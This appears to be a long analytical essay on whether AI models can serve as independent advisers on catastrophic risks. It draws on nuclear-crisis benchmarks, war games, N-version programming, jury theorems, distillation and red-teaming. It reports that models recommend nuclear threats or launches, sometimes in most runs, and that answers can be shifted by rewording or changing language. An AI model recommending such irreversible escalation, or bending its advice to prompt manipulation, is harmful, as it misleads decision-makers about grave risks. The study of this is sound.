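Researchers can measure how far AI systems agree about grave risks even when the right answer is unknown. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, their middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Models released since March 2026 agreed with one another more closely than older models did.

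Kauk does not treat these answers as independent judgments. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models may largely be repeating an average of what people have written. A panel of them could suggest a consensus that human experts do not share. The models also disagree enough to allow adviser shopping, since about a dozen of the 241 put the risk below 3.5%. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, so a laboratory could get more reassuring advice by paying less.

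### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Questions about the use of force are closer to the five laboratories' problem, because the adviser has to recommend an action. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international relations. In 76 scenarios, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate a crisis. The rest concern arms control agreements, intervention against another state's nuclear programme (non-proliferation), and whether to build nuclear weapons (proliferation), with 25 scenarios on each.

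In one escalation scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The model must recommend one of five responses: avoiding escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening a nuclear strike, or launching one. Jensen and colleagues turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by putting different countries in the decision-maker's place and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 answers across all models. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and stronger ones have since appeared.

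The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their escalation answers. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest share, and GLM, from Zhipu AI, had the highest. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

| Decision | Pairs of models that differed significantly, out of 28 | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
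|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 27 | 43% |
| Arms control | 10 | 65% |
| Non-proliferation | 5 | 63% |
| Proliferation | 0 | 99% |

The number of model pairs that differed significantly depends partly on the number of scenarios, because differences are easier to detect with 76 scenarios than with 25. On arms control, the share of answers against cooperating ranged from 41% to 72%, a wider range than for nuclear recommendations, yet only ten pairs differed significantly. The models did agree on proliferation, where each advised against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. But every proliferation prompt included an opinion from local officials, such as a concern that building a weapon would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This wording may explain some of the agreement.

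A model that was cautious about one decision was not always cautious about another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but advised against arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Governments choosing a single adviser for its restraint would have to test it on each kind of decision they would use it for.

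### One model, several answers

Running each prompt five times is much like having five governments separately ask the same model about the same crisis. All five governments would have received the same recommendation on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, at least one government would have received a nuclear recommendation while at least one other received a non-nuclear recommendation.

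The unilateralist's curse can arise even if everyone uses the same model. About 20% of DeepSeek's escalation answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. On 42% of prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from these prompts. These figures imply that if five governments had each given DeepSeek the same prompt, at least one would have received a nuclear recommendation on roughly 46% of prompts, more than twice the rate for a single government.

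Kauk's repeated questions show the same problem with numerical estimates. Differences between models and their reasoning settings accounted for only 54% of the variance in single answers. The other 46% arose between runs of the same model at the same setting. If laboratories using different models all switched to the same one but still consulted it separately, the standard deviation of their answers would typically fall by only about a third (√0.46 ≈ 0.68).

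The inconsistency also appears outside multiple-choice questions. An earlier test, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), let five models answer in their own words. Their recommendations varied far more than differences in phrasing alone would explain.

Publishing a single verdict could remove this scatter. The adviser's operator would ask the model each question many times, combine the answers by a fixed rule, and give every actor the same result. In Kauk's data, averaging five runs raised the share of variance due to real differences between models and settings from 54% to 85%. Like any pooled verdict, a published one would restrain only the actors who followed it.

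The operator would also need to control the wording of the prompt, because an actor free to write its own could try different wordings to get a favourable answer from the same adviser. Jensen and colleagues found that adding two sentences, one describing the situation as a threat to the state's survival and one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option, raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The addition had no significant effect on the other five models.

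The country being advised mattered more. Across all eight models, nuclear recommendations made up 31% of answers when the adviser served North Korea and 10% when it served the United States. For GLM, the figures were 55% and 13%. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and models sometimes cited China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But rival states that relied on the same adviser could still receive opposite recommendations in otherwise identical situations.

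Language can have an even larger effect. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against a rival that could not retaliate. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions mentioned neither casualties nor ethics. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. When the country it advised was already winning comfortably, the rates were 40% and 0%.

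Telling the model which language to reason in also changed the result. In the game that Claude's side was already winning, an instruction to write its analysis in English raised the launch rate for the English prompt from 40% to 93%, while an instruction to write it in Japanese gave 37%. A single adviser would therefore need a fixed working language as well as fixed wording, with its verdict translated only after it was reached.

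### A shared readiness to escalate

Five of the nine models Touchent tested recommended a launch in most runs, in every condition and language. The five came from different developers: OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If launching was the wrong advice, requiring models from five developers would not have prevented the mistake.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) found a similar pattern in a longer simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time from a ladder that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence and never chose any of the ladder's eight options for giving ground, which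 ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

The models shared this pattern but differed in how far they escalated. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Claude threatened a strategic nuclear strike more often than the other two but never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose to start one once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the simulation randomly made its choice more extreme to imitate an accident.

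GPT-5.2's behavior also varied sharply between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A regulator who tested it only without deadlines would have judged it the most restrained of the three models. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure from those of each crisis's other details.

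Models often used nuclear weapons in Payne's simulation but almost never recommended doing so in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, and either side could cross the nuclear threshold on any turn. The models were also playing to win against an opponent who might escalate first, while the benchmark asked for a single recommendation. GPT-5.2 was tested in both of these studies and in Touchent's. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers but in at least 93% of runs under every condition of Touchent's game. A model's caution on one task may therefore be a poor guide to how it will advise when a problem is posed differently.

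An older benchmark from the same group, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), tested seven models from 2024 on 66,473 questions built from 400 scenarios. The models gave similar answers about alliances and mostly favoured international cooperation. They differed significantly only on escalation. Alibaba's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, according to *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary from CSIS, the Washington research institute that helped to build both benchmarks.

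Models from the same developer could also differ. When given three options, the smaller of Meta's two Llama 3.1 models recommended using force 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. Results by country also differed between the benchmarks. The 2024 models tended to recommend more escalation to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia, but in 2026 the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations. The two tests used different models, scenarios and options, so it is unclear which of these caused the change.

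### Different caution, same mistake

Advisers can differ in how cautious they are on average and still make the same mistake. Suppose three proposed steps have true chances of disaster of 2%, 5% and 30%. A bold adviser estimates them at 2%, 5% and 3%, and a cautious one at 6%, 15% and 9%. The cautious adviser's estimates are three times as high, yet both have missed whatever makes the third step so dangerous.

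If the actors refuse any step with an estimated risk above 10%, the bold adviser approves all three steps and the cautious one refuses only the second. Both approve the worst step, and averaging their estimates would still approve it, because the average for that step is 6%. The two advisers' errors across the three steps have a correlation of 0.98, even though the advisers would score very differently on a benchmark of average caution.

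The 27 differing pairs in the nuclear benchmark show that governments following different models would receive scattered advice. They are not evidence that the models err independently, which studies of questions with known answers can at least try to establish. Whether pooling the advice would improve it depends on what the right answers were.

On average, the eight models made nuclear recommendations in about 14% of cases. Whether pooling their advice would improve it depends on how often a wise adviser would have made such recommendations, which the data don't show. If the answer is also 14%, some models made them too often and others too rarely, and pooling might correct both errors. But if a wise adviser would never have made them, all eight models made them too often, and averaging would preserve that shared error.

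Jensen and colleagues had neither correct answers nor human experts' answers to compare with the models' choices. Even expert answers might not have settled which choices were right, since experts disagree about when a nuclear threat deters an enemy and when it provokes one. Payne's games had winners, but winning does not show that a model gives good advice. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, largely by escalating further than its opponents would. Scoring advisers by victories would have rewarded the escalation that a common adviser on irreversible steps is supposed to restrain.

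Indirect tests can still expose a bad adviser. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) propose checking whether a model is accurate on similar questions with known answers, and whether its estimates improve as it receives relevant evidence. They asked panels of simulated experts, each panel run on a single model, to predict how often AI agents would succeed at hacking tasks. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, but were little better than noise when the panels did not know which agents and tests were involved. An adviser that failed such checks would be unfit for harder questions, though passing them would not prove that it could judge an unprecedented disaster.

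Lorenz and Fritz also found that one persistent gap between the models' estimates and those of human experts came from an ambiguous question about ransomware. When they clarified the question and asked again, the estimates became consistent. Some other apparent disagreements about risk may also come from different readings of the question.

### Adjusting one adviser's caution

It may be easy to make a single adviser more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a 14-day war game in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. They scored each country's actions from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They then changed either the model's instructions or its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are.

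| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The changes also narrowed the spread of countries' scores, which ranged from about 1 to 12 at temperature 1 and from about 1 to 5 at temperature 0.01. Nuclear actions disappeared with the instruction to consider de-escalation, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

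Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion, since it comes from one small model, one game and ten runs of each version. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so the calmer advice may have been worse in other ways. A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, even if that answer is wrong. It also does not make different models agree, since the two Llama models that differed by 26 points both ran at temperature zero.

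A more cautious adviser also rejects more good steps. In the bell-curve model used for the five laboratories, if the operator of a single adviser subtracts 0.5 from every estimate, the adviser's chance of approving the step worth −1 falls from 16% to 7%, but its chance of rejecting the step worth +1 rises from 16% to 31%. This may be sensible when the harm would be irreversible, but it does not make the adviser any better at telling the two steps apart.

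If the operator published a single verdict, it could add the cautious instruction once for everyone. If each laboratory ran its own copy of the model, the boldest could delete that instruction.

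## Whether independence can be built on purpose, and what it costs

Today's AI advisers share many of their mistakes, but governments could pay for new ones designed to make different mistakes. Software engineers have tried something similar for decades with N-version programming, which Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method assumes that these programs will rarely fail on the same input.

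### Separate teams and shared faults

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs. Students wrote nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 tests to count as finished, and was then run on a million more.

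Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together on only about 127 tests.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same tests. One Irvine program and one Virginia program failed together on 325 tests, and about half of all the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson traced these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge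 of mathematics, not to the specification.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Voting still helped, however. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that majority votes among three of the programs were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Some trios were still less reliable than some single programs.

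### Hard inputs and different methods

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how separate teams can fail together without influencing each other. Some inputs are harder than others, and they defeat different teams alike. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. If two teams work entirely apart, the chance that both fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

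P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is the value expected if failures were independent. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise.

Suppose that on 1% of inputs half of all programs fail, and on the rest none do. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. Separating the teams further would not help, because in this example they were already completely separate.

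In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) replied that teams can also use deliberately different methods. An input that is hard for programmers using method A might be easy for those using method B. With a separate difficulty for each method, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = mean of θA × mean of θB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance measures how strongly programs built with the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose B's programs also fail 0.5% of the time, but only one in ten of them fails on the inputs that are hard for A, and the rest of their failures are on other inputs. A program built with A and one built with B then fail together on 0.05% of inputs, a fifth as often as two programs built with A. If B's programs never failed on A's hard inputs, the pair would fail together less often than independent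 programs would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real project. They mention one experiment that found such a pattern, but call it contrived.

The benefit also depends on how the versions combine. It is most secure when either of two channels can shut down a plant, which is like a panel where any adviser can veto a step. Under majority voting, different advisers can make more errors than copies of one adviser. For example, three unusual kinds of dangerous step might each make up 1% of proposals. One adviser wrongly approves the first two kinds, another the last two, and a third the first and last. Each adviser is wrong on 2% of proposals, but the majority approves all three kinds and is wrong on 3%. Three copies of one adviser would be wrong on 2%. With a veto, the three different advisers would stop all of these steps.

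### What safety regulators accept

Nuclear plants show how hard it is to prove that a safeguard is reliable. The computerised system that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor in Britain was meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the country's nuclear inspectorate accepted a figure of one in 1,000 after an analysis showed that the risk would still be tolerable. Engineers need about 4,600 realistic demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident of even that figure from testing alone, and about 46,000 to be as confident of one in 10,000.

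If two versions of a program each fail once in 1,000 demands, an engineer cannot multiply the figures and claim that both will fail together only once in a million, because that calculation assumes their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very high reliability life-critical software needs. For AI advisers, the equivalent test would require thousands of irreversible steps whose outcomes were already known. A regulator could check that developers had used different methods, but not that the resulting advisers would judge an unprecedented disaster independently.

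Regulators in other industries have also been reluctant to rely on diversity. The civil aviation guidelines that Littlewood and colleagues describe do not require several versions of software. A company may use several versions in place of some other safeguards if it demonstrates the benefit. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but their certification did not depend on it. In a Swedish railway system that Knight and Leveson describe, signals turn red if two programs disagree. When waiting is safe, a panel of advisers could similarly refuse any step its members disagree on.

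### When every judge has the same evidence

Advisers built by different methods may still start from the same evidence, which limits the accuracy of even a very large group. Dietrich and List (2004) explain this limit in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In Condorcet's model, each juror receives separate evidence of the truth, whereas in theirs the truth produces a single body of evidence, which is all the jurors know about the case.

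An ideal reader would draw the best possible conclusion from the evidence the jurors share. If each juror has a better than even chance of reaching that conclusion, and their errors are independent once the evidence is fixed, the majority of a growing jury becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal reader. But the ideal reader can be wrong when the evidence is misleading. In an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and List (2002) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. Adding jurors would not correct the mistake, because they would all see the same hair.

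Let q be the chance that the evidence points the right way, and M the chance that the majority reads it as an ideal reader would. If M is the same whichever way the evidence points, then

P(majority is right) = qM + (1 − q)(1 − M)

The table assumes that the evidence points the right way 90% of the time and that each adviser reads it correctly 70% of the time.

| Chance of a correct verdict | One adviser | Eleven advisers | Unlimited advisers |
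|---|---|---|---|
| When the evidence is sound | 70% | 92% | 100% |
| When the evidence is misleading | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| Overall | 66% | 84% | 90% |

A larger panel is more accurate overall but less accurate when the evidence misleads, because advisers who misread that evidence and happen to be right are more likely to be outvoted. Dietrich and List also prove that even a jury of unlimited size may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Likewise, if safe and dangerous steps are equally common in this example, a unanimous panel of any size can justify at most 90% confidence that a step is safe. Adding advisers could therefore never satisfy a rule that required 99% confidence before an irreversible step.

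AI models fit this theorem fairly well when they have learned from much the same text. Interpreting that text better would make them agree more closely but would not reveal a danger that the text leaves out. This may be one reason the more accurate models on public leaderboards shared more of their errors. The fit is not perfect, since developers also use private data and many advisers look up new material when they answer. The 90% ceiling rises only if some of that material contains evidence that the common text lacks.

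### Ways to make advisers differ

Separate training data is the remedy the theorem most directly supports. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) provides some evidence that data matters, citing research by Li and colleagues (2025) that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity inside models. That research does not show how many shared errors separate data would remove. Splitting the available text between developers would also leave each adviser less to learn from, so it would probably be better to give each one an additional source the others lack, such as accident records, laboratory measurements or physical simulations. Safety engineers similarly give an aircraft instruments that measure its speed by different physical principles.

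Kim and colleagues found that using models from separate developers has so far helped only a little, as did Kohli. But those models differed because the companies had worked apart, as Knight and Leveson's students did, and nobody had designed them to make errors on different questions. These results therefore don't show that deliberate differences would fail.

The evidence on architecture is mixed. Usama and Chang compared the internal activity of language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They used a similarity score on which 1 means two models represent a set of problems in the same way. Pairs of models scored 0.90 on problems that most models got wrong and 0.83 on those that most got right. Mathematics was the only subject in which models were less similar on hard problems than on easy ones. Similarity also fell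 from 0.88 when the models were reading a problem to 0.27 when they were producing an answer.

These scores are a poor guide to shared mistakes. Pairs of models that gave different answers had more similar internal activity than pairs that gave the same answer, and untrained models with random settings scored higher than trained ones. Kim and colleagues compared wrong answers directly and found somewhat more agreement between models with the same base architecture. A rule requiring different architectures might therefore help a little, at least if the advisers did not learn from the same text.

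A simpler option is to ask one model several versions of a question. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, had GPT-3.5 restate yes-or-no questions in three ways and then took majority votes of three answers. Votes among three Llama models answering the same restatement were on average 11 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three models. Votes among one Llama model's answers to all three restatements were 11 points more accurate than that model's best single result. With GPT models, voting across models was 4 points less accurate than the best single model, and voting across restatements was 1 point less accurate than the best single restatement.

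That advantage is less impressive than it looks. One Llama model answered fewer than 10% of the restated questions correctly on one test, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the scoring counted unclear answers as wrong. On two of the three tests, GPT-4 did better answering the original question once than voting across restatements. The models are also several generations old, and Scarinci and colleagues later found that varying the models helped more than varying the instructions. Restating a question can reveal ambiguity, but it gives the model no new evidence.

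Panels can also give more weight to advisers with unusual errors. In Douven's forecasting experiment, the size of a model's weight correlated at 0.48 with how independent its errors were, and hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, some of that relationship could be due to chance. Nine of the models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. On a panel judging danger, a stronger warning from such an adviser would make the verdict more reassuring. That might improve accuracy on average, but it would be hard to defend to the actors who had to obey the verdict.

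The weighted forecast was also only slightly better than answering 50% to every question. Its mean squared error was 0.241, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time and 0.313 for the plain average. A formula that used only the difference between two models' forecasts scored 0.243. That formula can only produce answers between 27% and 73%, so part of its success probably came from avoiding overconfidence rather than from cancelling errors.

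### Distillation

Developers who learn from each other's models can lose whatever independence they have. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to an existing model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. This passes on skills cheaply, but it can also pass on mistakes, because the student has no separate way to identify the teacher's wrong answers.

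Suppose a teacher model is wrong on 20% of questions. Its student model copies the teacher's answer on half of all questions. On the other half, it errs independently, also 20% of the time. Both models are then wrong on 12% of questions, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. This could happen even if the models had different owners, designs and countries of origin.

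NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation generally legitimate, but accuse these companies of evading restrictions and making it the core of their development strategy.

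The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common way for models to learn from one another, said American companies use it too, and accused Washington of a double standard.

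The two governments' dispute over whether these companies did anything wrong matters little for independence, because permitted distillation can spread errors as easily as forbidden distillation. If distillation is as common as the ministry maintains, dependence may extend well beyond the six companies. Neither side measured how much distillation affects the models' mistakes, and a student model can also learn from other data that corrects its teacher's errors.

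Distillation may explain some of the agreement between models from rival countries. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models recommended nuclear launches in Touchent's game as readily as OpenAI's and Google's did. But all four could have learned this from similar public text or similar training methods, and the experiment cannot separate those causes. A diversity rule would need to cover where a model's training data came from as well as who developed it. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports that the advisory lists the American models each company targeted. A panel's organisers could use such information to avoid counting a model and one distilled from it as two independent advisers.

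### What independence costs

One drawback of choosing an unusual adviser is that it may be a worse one. The two programs built with method A, described earlier, fail together on 0.25% of inputs. If a manager replaces one of them with a program built by a very different method, which fails on 60% of the inputs that are hard for A and on many others, the pair becomes less reliable, failing together on 0.3% of inputs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that managers rarely know enough about their methods to predict whether such a change will help.

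Shape of Code estimates that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, and reports that language models have revived interest in the idea by making programs cheaper to write. Not every cost multiplies, since teams can share one specification and engineers can find faults by comparing the versions' outputs. A panel of AI advisers made by adjusting copies of one model would be cheap, but the advisers would still share much of what the copies had in common. Training each adviser separately would cost far more.

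A government could instead spend the money improving one adviser. Suppose deliberate diversity lowered the correlation between five advisers' errors from 0.6 to 0.3. In the bell-curve model used for the five laboratories, the chance of approving a step worth −1 based on the advisers' average estimate would fall from 11% to about 7%. A single adviser could match this if its developer reduced the typical size of its errors by a third. It is not known which approach would be cheaper, and the answer may change as models improve.

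Keeping developers apart can also stop them from correcting each other. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. A strict rule separating AI developers might likewise prevent them from sharing a discovery about how their models fail. The rule could let them exchange warnings and test results while keeping their training data and methods separate, but even warnings would make their systems somewhat more alike.

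The most serious drawback may be that more companies would be able to build the most powerful systems. If ten developers instead of five could each take the step worth −1 on their own, and their judgments were independent, the chance that at least one would take it would rise from 58% to 82%. More developers could also mean more pressure to race. A pooled verdict that bound them all would address the risk of one developer acting alone, but they might still neglect safety to reach the next decision sooner.

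Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether one Western project or several should develop artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. It is about who should develop such systems, not who should advise on risk. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety when rivals examine each other's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

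The effect on racing between the United States and China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could give the United States a larger lead and so more time to pause later. However, China might respond by combining its own projects, and it might be politically difficult to stop a project founded to beat China. Bureaucracy and lost innovation could also shrink the lead. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more resources to secure them, but it would be a more tempting target for thieves.

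Forethought argues for keeping several projects mainly because a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and it would be easier to build a system with a hidden loyalty to a small group. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks how well either arrangement is governed matters more than the number of projects.

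Two of the arrangements it suggests would have opposite effects on the independence of advisers. In one, a central project would do the initial training and share its models with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. Customers could choose between suppliers, but every adviser would inherit errors from the same initial training. In the other, several projects would continue to train their own models but would need a central body's approval before training much more capable ones. That would preserve separate sources of advice while limiting the race between the projects, provided the central body could refuse all of them.

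## Whether red teams and AI debate improve risk judgments

An actor who cannot get independent advisers can still have someone challenge the advice they do get. A red team is a group of people or AI systems appointed to find faults in a plan or judgment. It could work with a panel of advisers or a single authoritative one. The table compares four ways to organise such criticism.

| Design | How it runs | Who decides | What error it can catch |
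|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One member argues against the group's plan on instruction | The group | A weak step in the group's reasoning |
| Rival team | A separate team writes its own assessment from the same evidence | Whoever commissioned the assessments | An assumption that the main team never questioned |
| Debate before a judge | Two advisers argue for opposite answers | A judge, who may know less than either | A false claim that an opponent can expose |
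| Mutual criticism | AI agents review one another's work and revise it | The agents or their coordinator | A slip that one agent makes and another notices |

All four depend on evidence that some participant already has, so none can reveal a danger of which nobody has any evidence.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

In 1986, the management researchers David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared two ways of building disagreement into planning with seeking consensus. Groups analysed a business case, and judges scored their assumptions and plans. Some groups used devil's advocacy, in which the opposition criticises the original plan. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the opposition must also offer a rival plan. The rest talked until they reached a consensus. Both forms of opposition led to better decisions than consensus did, but left members less satisfied.

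Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, found much the same with middle managers. Managers who had faced opposition reported rethinking their assumptions more but accepted their group's decision less readily. With practice, groups decided faster and better. Opposition may help by making fuller use of group members' abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either form of opposition clearly outperformed the average of their members, while consensus groups did not.

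Lower acceptance is a serious drawback if rival laboratories all have to follow the verdict. Any laboratory that ignores it can still take the step alone, so a slightly worse verdict that all five accept could restrain them better.

Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 comparison with a computer business game and found that people were more satisfied with opposition than with consensus. Groups using dialectical inquiry also spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko took as a sign of long-term thinking. But they did not show that the extra spending paid off, and spending more may not mean the groups were more careful. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies. The experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while studies in real organisations supported dialectical inquiry.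 Fjermestad notes that the organisations had leaders and the experimental groups did not.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned criticism could replace real disagreement. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes a 1998 experiment on this question. People in groups of four considered how much money an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script the messages each participant seemed to get from the others. Every participant favoured a low award. Some then read arguments for a high award from a member who apparently believed them, while others read the same arguments from a member the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

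Participants who faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to keep their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with a dissenter who typed from a script. The dissenter was sincere in one version and an appointed advocate in the other three, where the advocate's own view was respectively unknown, contrary to the script, and known to match it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more and better solutions. The advocate who openly agreed with the script was no more useful than the other two advocates.

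Discounting a devil's advocate is partly rational. Suppose one step in ten is dangerous, and a sincere critic objects to 70% of dangerous steps and 20% of safe ones. An objection from this critic raises the probability that a step is dangerous from 10% to 28%. An objection from an advocate who objects to every step leaves it at 10%, unless the arguments themselves are persuasive. But this does not explain why an advocate known to believe the script had so little effect. Nemeth suggests that people treat anyone in a role differently, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

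These two experiments measured how people thought but did not test whether they reached a correct answer. An AI adviser most resembles a sincere dissenter when it gives a higher estimate of the danger before anyone asks it to object. The same system becomes a devil's advocate if it is instructed to find fault.

### Team B

In the mid-1970s, a board of outside advisers to the American president believed that official intelligence understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. The board persuaded George Bush, then Director of Central Intelligence, to let outside experts examine the same secret evidence that official analysts used. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) reviewed the exercise.

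There were three outside teams. Two studied technical questions, which Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* identifies as the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the threat Soviet air defences posed to American bombers. The third, under Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims, and its report made the name "Team B" famous. The outsiders and the government's analysts wrote their drafts separately, then met formally three times.

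The two sides learned from each other on the technical questions but argued about Soviet aims with little give and take. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the findings of the outside team on Soviet aims. The advisory board had helped to pick the members, who represented only one part of the range of expert opinion. The committee also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to argue with prestigious, articulate outsiders. Skilled debaters can win such an argument even when their estimate is less accurate.

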